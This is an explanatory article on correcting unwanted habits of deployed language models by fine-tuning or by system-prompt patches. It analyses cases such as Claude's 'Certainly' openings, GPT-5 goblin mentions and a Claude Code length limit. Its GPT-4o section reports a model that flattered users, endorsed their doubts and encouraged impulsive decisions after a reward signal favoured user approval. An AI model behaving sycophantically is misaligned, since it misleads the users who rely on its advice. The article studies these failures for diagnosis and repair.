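# Correcting quirks in deployed language models: fine-tuning compared with hidden instructions

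## What a quirk is, and the two places to correct it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Companies train a model on very large amounts of text and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. During training, the model can pick up a quirk, which is an unwanted behaviour that it shows unusually often across many unrelated conversations. For example, it may start many replies with the same word, flatter its users, or mention goblins in answers that have nothing to do with them.

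The developer can correct a quirk in two places, the model's weights and the text the model receives. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. Fine-tuning changes them by training the finished model further. A prompt patch leaves the weights alone and adds an instruction to the text that users do not ordinarily see. Developers often use both on the same quirk, one after the other.

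### The "Certainly" case

In the summer of 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's most capable model, began too many replies with "Certainly". Anthropic at first dealt with this in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. In the prompt of July 12, published in its dated public record, *System Prompts*, Anthropic told Claude to answer directly and leave out filler such as "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!". It added, "Specifically, Claude avoids starting responses with the word 'Certainly' in any way." In an August blog post, *Anthropic Release Notes*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took the passage as a hint of annoying behaviour that Anthropic had tried to correct. The passage was still in the prompt on September 9 but was gone by October 22.

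Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character and fine-tuning at Anthropic, explained what had happened in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). She said the model had picked up the habit during training and started basically everything with "Certainly". She listed the other words because the model would otherwise have swapped one affirmation for another. Naming the exact phrase and forbidding it helped, "for whatever reason". Anthropic then improved the training so that the habit went away, and removed the line. Askell said only that Claude does affirmations "a bit less".

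Askell did not mind an occasional "sure". She used absolute wording, "never" or its equivalent, to make the model say it less often, perhaps "a couple of percent of the time and not 20 or 30%". Those figures are illustrative, not measured. She had earlier made the same point about the written principles that Anthropic uses in training, where mild wording might get 40% of the wanted behaviour and "never ever" the 80% that the company was after. A reader who takes a line in a system prompt as a literal statement of what Anthropic wants will therefore often misread it.

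She called patching by system prompt the "less robust but faster" way to solve a problem. This was a practitioner's judgement about the models of 2024, and she gave no measurements of robustness or speed. The practice was still in use in September 2026, when Willison found new lines on answering style in the system prompt of Claude Fable 5.1. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* borrows the software term "hotfix" for such lines, meaning short instructions used until a more robust fix is ready.

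The public record supports Askell's sequence of events but does not show how much effect the training had. The October 22 prompt belongs to a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose identifier has the same date, so Anthropic changed the prompt and the weights together. The new prompt also contains a general request to avoid rote words and phrases, which alone could have kept "Certainly" rare. Neither Askell nor the published prompts give a count of affirmations at any stage. The same prompt added an instruction against a different quirk, telling Claude to "NEVER" start with caveats about its own directness, such as "I aim to be direct".

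### How a reply comes about

A model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Write θ for the weights, s for the system prompt, x for the conversation so far and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is then

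P(y | s, x; θ) = P(y₁ | s, x; θ) × P(y₂ | s, x, y₁; θ) × P(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

A prompt patch changes s. Fine-tuning changes θ. Both alter the same probabilities, which is why either can suppress the same habit.

The "Certainly" habit belongs mostly to the first factor, and an example with invented numbers shows why Askell listed the synonyms. Suppose the model opens with "Certainly" 25% of the time, with some other affirmation 15% of the time, and plainly 60% of the time. An instruction that removed only "Certainly" would redistribute that 25% proportionally among the other openings. Affirmations would then make up 15/75, or 20%, of openings, which is half the original 40%.

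The system prompt is ordinary text, which the model reads through the same weights as everything else. OpenAI calls one form of it the developer prompt. Besides corrections, Anthropic uses the system prompt to supply the current date and facts about its products, and to encourage formatting habits. Anthropic's overview page, *System prompts*, says that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. So outsiders see only part of what the company tells its models.

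### Ways to change the weights

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example replies that show the wanted behaviour, and an algorithm makes those replies more probable by adjusting θ in small steps to lower the sum of −log P(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) over their tokens. For the "Certainly" habit, the examples would be good answers that start with their substance.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on replies it writes itself. A reward signal scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often derive from people's choices between two replies, which Askell said contain a lot of detail. For instance, some raters care about correct semicolon use, and their preference enters the data even though another person looking at the same pair would not see what decided the choice. A verbal habit could enter the same way, though Askell did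 not claim that "Certainly" did and only called it an artifact of training. Developers can also have a model choose which of two replies better fits a written principle, then train on its choices. Askell said this lets Anthropic add data for a missing trait relatively quickly.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The developer can store BA separately and remove it later, so a change to the weights need not be permanent.

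The bluntest remedy is rollback, where the developer returns users to an earlier version of the model. It requires no new training or instructions, but it discards any other improvements made since that version, and it works only if the earlier version lacked the quirk.

Only the model's developer can always use all of these. A company that builds a product on the developer's API, the interface through which outside software sends text to the model, writes its own system prompt. It can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that as a service or has released the weights, and it can return to an older version only while the developer keeps one running. Anthropic's prompt updates cover its own apps and not the API, so the line about "Certainly" did not help such companies, but better training reached them as soon as they moved to the new version. Users can only ask the model to behave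 differently, either in the conversation or through a setting for standing preferences in Claude's apps. Askell suggested opening a conversation with a request such as "be a New Yorker version of yourself and never apologize".

### A quirk as a rate

Because the software draws each token at random, the same question can produce the quirk one time and not the next. A quirk is therefore a rate, the number of replies that show the behaviour divided by the number of replies examined, and one bad reply is weak evidence of how high that rate is. Few people would mind a model that opens 2% of its replies with "Certainly", but a user who sends it ten requests still has an 18% chance of seeing that opening at least once. Ten clean replies are also weak evidence, because a model with a true rate of 20% will produce them about one time in nine.

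Askell had seen people make this mistake. Users complained that Claude was getting worse during periods when, in the cases she looked into, Anthropic had changed neither the model nor the system prompt. She attributed this partly to luck. A request that worked two months ago and fails today may have had an even chance of working both times, which the user would discover by trying it four or ten times. An even chance produces a success followed by a failure a quarter of the time. When she works on a system prompt, she runs it against thousands of requests. A sample of 1,000 is enough to distinguish the 20% and 2% rates in her example, since their standard errors are about 1.3 and 0.4 percentage points.

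The sample also has to include the topics where the quirk appears. Sycophancy, for example, means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of personal guidance that found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two topics that stood out from the rest. An overall average would have hidden these high rates, and a test set of coding questions might have missed the problem altogether.

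### Correction rate and invariance rate

A fix can fail by leaving the quirk in place or by changing replies that were already fine. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, measured these two failures separately. They used written rules to correct a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. One rule was "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". It should change the label of a sentence that calls the tacos "the bomb" but not affect a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant. They measured the correction rate, which is the share of relevant cases in which the fix produces the wanted behaviour, and the invariance rate, which is the share of irrelevant cases in which it leaves the output unchanged.

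One of their results shows why a tester needs both measures. When they placed the rule in front of the input, which is close to what a prompt patch does, the model got 68.7% of the relevant cases right in one set of tests, up from 50.0%. Its invariance rate was 63.8%, so the rule also changed more than a third of the answers that should have stayed the same. The measures carry over to a modern chatbot, but the percentages do not, because the model was small and had not been trained as a general assistant.

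Suppose a model often opens its replies with "Certainly", and a tester wants to compare two fixes. The tester takes 1,000 relevant conversations, in which a user asks for a task and the reply should open plainly, and 1,000 irrelevant ones, in which a fix should make no difference. The irrelevant ones include requests for a scene in which a butler answers "Certainly, madam". The tester runs all 2,000 without a fix, then again with each fix.

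| | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations that open plainly, of 1,000 | 750 | 980 | 940 |
| Correction rate | n/a | 98% | 94% |
| Irrelevant conversations left unchanged, of 1,000 | n/a | 940 | 990 |
| Invariance rate | n/a | 94% | 99% |

Fix A removes "Certainly" from more conversations than fix B does, but it also disturbs more of the conversations where the quirk isn't relevant. If one conversation in ten is relevant, then out of 100,000 conversations, fix A leaves 200 with the quirk and disturbs 5,400 others, while fix B leaves 600 and disturbs 900. If a disturbed reply is as bad as a surviving "Certainly", fix A is better only when more than about 56% of all conversations are relevant. In practice, some disturbances are harmless and others are worse than the quirk, so somebody has to read the disturbed replies.

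The "before" column matters as well. A correction rate of 98% is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because 75% of the relevant replies were already fine. Murty and colleagues saw the same effect with real restaurant reviews. The unpatched model agreed with their rules 91.5% of the time, because most reviewers who like the food also like the service, and their full patching system raised that only to 95.8%. On reviews where the two opinions differed, it raised agreement from 52.1% to 79.6%.

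Disturbances are harder to measure in chat replies than in review labels, which either change or stay the same. A chatbot rarely writes the same paragraph twice, even when the model has not been modified. A tester can run the unfixed model twice on the same prompts, measure how much its replies differ, and count only differences beyond that amount as a disturbance.

### Four points of comparison

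Fine-tuning and prompt patches differ first in the resources they require. Askell called the system prompt "cheap to iterate on", and writing a sentence takes less work than preparing data and training a model. But the model has to process that sentence in every conversation for as long as it stays in the prompt, so after a year the patch may have used more resources than fine-tuning would have.

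Durability covers whether a fix still holds late in a long conversation, when a user pushes against it, and when the developer releases the next model. Askell's phrase "less robust" refers to durability.

The invariance rate measures side effects, which Askell warned can follow from any push on a model's behaviour. A model pressed to apologise less will tend to err towards rudeness, and one trained to stand its ground will sometimes insist on an error when the user is right, which she thought much more annoying than the original fault. A prompt's wording may also affect other replies. Willison wondered whether an example about a skateboarding axolotl in Fable 5.1's system prompt would make the model slightly more likely to mention axolotls elsewhere, though he did not test it.

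Finally, a prompt patch doesn't change the model's weights, so the quirk returns if a developer deletes the patch. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but we can't tell from a lower rate of "Certainly" alone whether the model has lost the habit or has only learned to suppress it in the situations that the training covered.

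## Incident reports from deployed systems

Askell described the "Certainly" habit from memory and gave no measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published accounts of three quirks that reached their users: flattery in GPT-4o, mentions of goblins in the GPT-5 series, and wordiness in Claude Code. The accounts give dates and sometimes counts, so readers can see how soon each fix arrived and, less often, what effect it had.

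### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it ran in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The cause was a training update that combined many small changes OpenAI had tested separately. Some were meant to make better use of user feedback, the app's memory of its users, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer a reply that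 agrees with them.

Adding a new training signal can reverse a model's behaviour even if the old signal is unchanged, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose training adds two scores, each multiplied by a weight. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply does, 0.75 to 0.65. Whenever the weight on the primary signal is below two thirds, the flattering reply scores higher and each step of training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

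Experiments support the idea that people reward agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research and public complaints up to October 1, 2026. It describes work by Sharma and colleagues in which replies that matched a user's stated view often got higher preference ratings. In three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, also described in the review, people who received validating advice became less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they rated the validating assistants higher on preference and trust.

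The same preference helps explain how the update passed its tests. Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use with those of other users. The test therefore favored much the same behavior as the new training signal, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

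By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the new version of GPT-4o was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, hoping to remove much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The prompt patch reached users first, but only shortly before the rollback. Its effect is hard to judge because OpenAI gives no rate of sycophantic replies before or after it. The older model also began to replace the faulty one within a day, so a fall in complaints could not have shown which fix was responsible. The rollback had a clearer effect because it removed the weights that the faulty training had produced, along with any improvements the update had made in memory and fresher data.

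OpenAI planned further repairs beyond these two steps. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would refine both its training techniques and its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 series

The goblin habit grew over several models, and OpenAI took months to find its source. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include both. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate, and the increases did not alarm the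 company at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to use playful language against pretension. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

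OpenAI then looked for a cause in its reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent (a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands), to compare replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

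That figure counts datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was. The comparison also does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself. Replies with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. The effect on the model would be the same, because training makes every token of a high-scoring reply more likely, including those that did not raise the score.

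### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions of goblins were in replies without that prompt. To see whether the style was spreading, OpenAI tracked replies with and without the prompt during training. As creature words became more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same relative proportion.

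This is possible because the model has only one set of weights. In the formula from the previous section, P(y | s, x; θ), the Nerdy prompt is one value of s, but the reward changed θ, which the model uses with every s. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a change in θ will affect the model's outputs only under the prompt used during training.

A simple calculation shows why the two rates might rise in proportion. A model computes a score z for each possible next token, and the token's probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens. If training adds an amount b to the score of "goblin" in every context, the word's probability is multiplied by about e^b everywhere, as long as it remains rare. When b is 1.1, the probability roughly triples, so a rate of 1% under the Nerdy prompt would become about 3%, and a rate of 0.01% elsewhere would become about 0.03%. OpenAI did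 not offer this explanation, and the real change to the weights was surely more complicated, but adding the same amount to the score everywhere would produce the pattern that OpenAI observed.

The evidence for transfer is good, but it does not come from a controlled test. OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, and wrote only that the evidence "suggests" the broader habit came from the Nerdy training. Researchers have begun to reproduce parts of this setup on a small scale. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a fine-tuning dataset of replies from a small model that was given a Nerdy-style prompt and told to include goblins.

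Later training could strengthen the habit because OpenAI reuses some replies that its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a playful reply that happens to mention a goblin earns a high reward, the model writes more replies with goblins. Some of these enter the SFT data, and the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

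Because of this loop, OpenAI had to correct two things in training. It removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, but the model could still have learned the word from old examples in the SFT data. So OpenAI also filtered out training data that contained creature words. Such a filter needs some care, because it can also remove replies where the word is relevant, such as an answer to a question about pigeons.

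OpenAI's one quicker remedy was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. This too was a prompt change, although it removed an instruction instead of adding one. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everybody else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. Retiring the Nerdy prompt could not remove the remaining third, which did not depend on it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

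### The instruction for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Correcting the reward and filtering the data can only affect later training, so OpenAI would have had to repeat some of GPT-5.5's training or train it further against the word to remove the habit. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt.

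Outsiders could read the instruction because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version. The instruction begins, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the line appears twice in the prompt. OpenAI has not explained the repetition.

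The wording resembles Anthropic's list of affirmations in the "Certainly" case. It names the words OpenAI had identified as tics, then adds a general phrase to cover likely substitutes. That phrase also covers frogs, which OpenAI's search had mostly ruled out as a tic. A programmer writing a game about frogs therefore depends on the exception and on the model's judgement of what is relevant.

Users discovered the line within about a week of GPT-5.5's release, and by Tuesday, April 28, it had become a joke on social media. It was not obvious that the line reflected a frequent habit. One reader on the forum LessWrong suggested that a tester had seen the model call software bugs "gremlins", an old engineering expression, and had mistaken it for a strange fixation. By then, Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, had partly confirmed the habit in a reply to a Google employee, who had found the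 word "goblin" several times in a single day's messages from an agent running on GPT-5.5. OpenAI published its full account on April 29. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) attributes the timing to the public attention.

The instruction applied only in Codex. Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, had no such instruction in its prompts. According to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*, Arena reported that GPT-5.5 used words such as "gremlin" and "troll" more often there. Mint gives no rates, but the report is useful because it comes from outside OpenAI and concerns the model without the instruction.

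OpenAI treated the model as still having the habit despite the instruction. Its account includes a command for users who want the creatures back. The command copies the GPT-5.5 instructions stored on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", which removes both copies of the instruction, and starts Codex with what is left.

### An outside test of the Codex prompt

OpenAI did not publish goblin rates for Codex with and without the line. One person attempted a similar comparison in *goblin mode 24 hours later*, the LessWrong post that started the discussion about gremlins. The tester sent short questions to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. Half of the runs had no system prompt, and half had the full Codex prompt.

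| Question, and what the tester counted | Model | No system prompt | Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n": answers of "goblin" | GPT-5.2 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A creature that starts with "G": answers of "goblin" | GPT-5.2 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
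| | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| What to discuss about fantasy and adventure: replies that mention goblins | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Goblins, good or bad: answers of "good" | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 produced no goblins in the first three tasks even without the prompt, so the prompt had nothing to suppress. With the prompt, GPT-5.2 produced fewer goblins, and GPT-5.4 produced fewer in one task and more in another. The two newest models gave completely different answers about whether goblins are good when the prompt was present, which is odd because the prompt forbids the subject.

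The tester took the lack of goblins as evidence that training had not produced them, and leaned slightly towards the view that coding personas sometimes bring them out. Ten replies per question were too few for the first conclusion, because a model that mentions goblins in 5% of its replies would mention none in ten replies 60% of the time. The exchanges were also brief, many with one-word answers, which left little room for the metaphors in which OpenAI had seen the habit. A commenter who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other reply of one conversation.

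The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the goblin instruction, a limit that matters more for comparing fixes. The Codex prompt also contains many instructions about tone and coding, and any part of the prompt might have caused the change in answers about good and bad goblins. To measure the effect of the goblin instruction, a tester would have to remove only that line and keep the rest of the prompt.

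### After GPT-5.5

The training correction could reach users only in a later model. The next family, GPT-5.6, first came out in July 2026, at least two months after OpenAI published its account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August versions began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6. So some users were still talking to a GPT-5.5 model more than four months after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality.

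It is not publicly known whether the correction worked. OpenAI's figures on goblins stop at GPT-5.5, and it did not name the first model trained entirely without the faulty reward and the creature examples. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. In September 2026 OpenAI published a note on how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna communicate. The note covers stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but it relies on selected pairs of examples and does not report how often these problems occur overall.

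OpenAI's accounts also leave unclear whether the goblin line stayed in Codex for later models. The removal command shows that Codex stores separate instructions for each model, so OpenAI could drop the line for a corrected model and keep it for GPT-5.5. Keeping it for both would be weak evidence that the habit had survived, because a developer may not bother to delete a leftover instruction that does little visible harm.

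### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's incident is the only one of the three in which the developer measured the effect of a single instruction, and the effect was harmful. In early 2026, Anthropic was preparing its coding agent, Claude Code, for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens.

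Anthropic worked on the problem by changing the model's training, its prompts, and how Claude Code presents the model's thinking to users. One prompt change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. A tool call is the model's request to do something outside the conversation, such as read a file or run a test. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. It released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

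Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating these complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, on a broader set of evaluations than before. On one of these evaluations, the length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limit in the April 20 release, four days after introducing the limit.

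The length limit was meant to correct a habit of Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so users of those older models experienced its side effect. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

A 25-word limit on the text between tool calls might harm a coding agent by removing useful notes along with the padding. A model can use this text to state what it has found and what it plans to do next, and it rereads the text at every later step. Anthropic did not test this explanation, but it would fit the company's remark that the model's verbosity helps it with hard problems.

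Anthropic attributes the weeks of clean results to a set of evaluations that was too narrow. Small samples can also hide such a drop. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks without the line and 67% with it, and a tester gives each version a different set of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.9 percentage points, so the drop would be hard to tell from chance. About 1,900 tasks per version would reduce the standard error to half the size of the drop. Using the same tasks for both versions would reduce the number needed. Anthropic has not said which evaluation showed the drop or how many tasks it contained.

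Most of the complaints had other causes. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and it reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and it fixed the bug on April 10. Both problems were over before Anthropic added the length limit on April 16. Only the ablation could separate the limit's effects from those of Opus 4.7, because both were released that day and a comparison of user feedback before and after would have mixed them.

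Even the ablation needs some caution. Anthropic wrote that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. When instructions interact, the effect of removing one depends on the others, so the same limit might do less damage in a different prompt. Anthropic also did not report how much the line shortened the model's replies, so readers cannot compare the 3% drop in coding quality with the reduction in length.

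Anthropic responded by slowing the release of prompt changes, because it no longer considers it safe to release an instruction as quickly as a developer can write one. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep ablating individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will also have a waiting period and a gradual release.

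### How long the fixes took

A developer can release new weights within days of a model's launch. The Chinese company Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and replaced it under the same name on September 25 with a version that repeated itself less. The original would make the same tool call more than once within a single response. Wu and colleagues use the case to warn testers that a model can change while its name stays the same. Three days is very little time to find and train a correction, so Xiaomi may have begun the work before the launch.

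| Quirk | Fix | Time taken | Published effect on the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | New system prompt | Same day that OpenAI recognised the problem | None |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Rollback | About 24 hours, starting the next day | Earlier model restored; no rate given |
| Goblins in GPT-5.4 | Nerdy personality retired | About four months after the first count | Mentions fell |
| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | Instruction in Codex | Added once testing in Codex had begun | None |
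| Goblins in later models | Reward removed and data filtered | At least two months from OpenAI's account to the next model family | None |
| Opus 4.7 verbosity | Length limit in Claude Code | Several weeks of tests; withdrawn after four days | None; 3% drop on one evaluation |
| MiMo repeated tool calls | Model replaced | Three days after launch | Xiaomi's own rates, which vary with the agent software |

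The times are measured from different starting points. The GPT-4o time starts when OpenAI recognised the problem, while the time for the Nerdy personality starts with a count that OpenAI did not yet consider alarming. Much of the delay in the goblin case was spent finding the cause. Developers can write a prompt patch without knowing the cause, which is an advantage, but it also makes it easy to patch a problem they have not understood.

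Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies that made the mistakes. They chose which measurements to publish, and they wrote about these quirks after users had noticed them. If a prompt patch had worked so well that nobody complained, or a training run had removed a quirk before launch, the company would probably not have published a report. The cases therefore cannot show how often either method succeeds.

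OpenAI's reports on GPT-4o and the goblins also give no measurements of how well its added instructions worked. OpenAI's command for removing the goblin instruction would let an outsider measure its effect by giving GPT-5.5 the same coding requests with and without it. If the model mentioned a goblin in 1% of replies without the instruction, about ten of 1,000 replies would mention one, and finding only zero or one in 1,000 replies with the instruction would be good evidence that it worked.

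## What each fix changes inside the model

Counting goblins in a model's replies with and without an instruction would measure the instruction's effect but not explain how it comes about. The instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so it must act on something else. Training does change the weights, but several different changes could produce the same low rate of goblins. A prompt only hides a quirk, but the common claim that training removes it fits poorly with what researchers have found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

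### How an instruction acts through attention

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The vectors the model computes on the way to its output are its activations. The model computes new activations for every text but uses the same weights each time, so an instruction can change only the activations.

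For each token, an attention layer computes a score for that token and every token before it. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to 1. Researchers call these shares attention weights, although they depend on the text and are not among the trained weights θ. The layer also computes a value vector from each token, and its output is the average of these vectors, weighted by the shares. Most layers do this several times in parallel, in separate heads, but one head is enough to show what a prompt does.

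Suppose a conversation has two tokens, with e^score values of 3 and 2. Their attention weights are 3/5 and 2/5, or 0.6 and 0.4. The developer then puts a one-token instruction before them, with an e^score of 5/3. This raises the total from 5 to 20/3, so the instruction receives a weight of 0.25 and the original tokens receive 0.45 and 0.30, which are still in a ratio of 3 to 2.

If α is the instruction's share, the new output is a mixture:

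output with the instruction = α × (value of the instruction) + (1 − α) × (output without it)

For example, if the values are single numbers and the two original tokens have values of 10 and 5, the output without the instruction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the instruction has a value of −4, the new output is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 8 = 5. Later layers can turn such a shift into a lower score for "Certainly". The share α can differ from token to token, so an instruction about openings may have a strong effect at the start of a reply and a weak one in the middle.

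### What a prefix cannot change

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses this formula to find the limits of prompting. It covers ordinary instructions and two more flexible methods, soft prompts and prefix-tuning. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that training can set to any values, including ones that don't correspond to words. Prefix-tuning inserts such vectors at every layer. Because prefix-tuning can reproduce the effect of any instruction, its limits apply to instructions too.

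A theorem about a single attention layer shows that a prefix cannot change the relative attention the layer gives to the tokens after it. The prefix can only scale that attention down and add its own contribution to the layer's output. If the prefix has n tokens, this contribution lies in the same space of at most n dimensions, whatever the user writes. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the attention scores, so it can change the ratio of attention between two tokens from 3 to 2 to 2 to 3, reversing which one gets more.

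The theorem assumes that the prefix doesn't change the vectors entering the layer. This is true of the first layer, where Petrov and colleagues confirmed the result on Meta's LLaMA language model. It is not true of later layers, because the prefix has already changed the first layer's output. From the second layer on, an instruction can change which of the user's tokens receive the most attention. Petrov and colleagues worked out this case for two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix adds terms to the score for a pair of tokens, but each term depends on only one of the two. Fine-tuning can also change how the two tokens interact. For deeper networks, they gave arguments and experiments but no proof.

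In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix for the same task achieved 0%. The model had learned to give the smallest digits the most attention first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

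Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. A second small model learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. Adding a trained prefix made it perform the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix could combine two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix trained on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred, reached only 1%. In a smaller model, LoRA learned that counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

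Correcting a quirk is usually more like choosing among the four tasks than like learning to count. A model that opens a quarter of its replies with "Certainly" opens the other three quarters in some other way, so the instruction only has to select a behaviour the model already has. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a prompt patch to fail against "Certainly" or goblins. A patch is less promising if the correction requires a skill the model lacks. For example, telling a model to count letters correctly may achieve little if it can't count them reliably.

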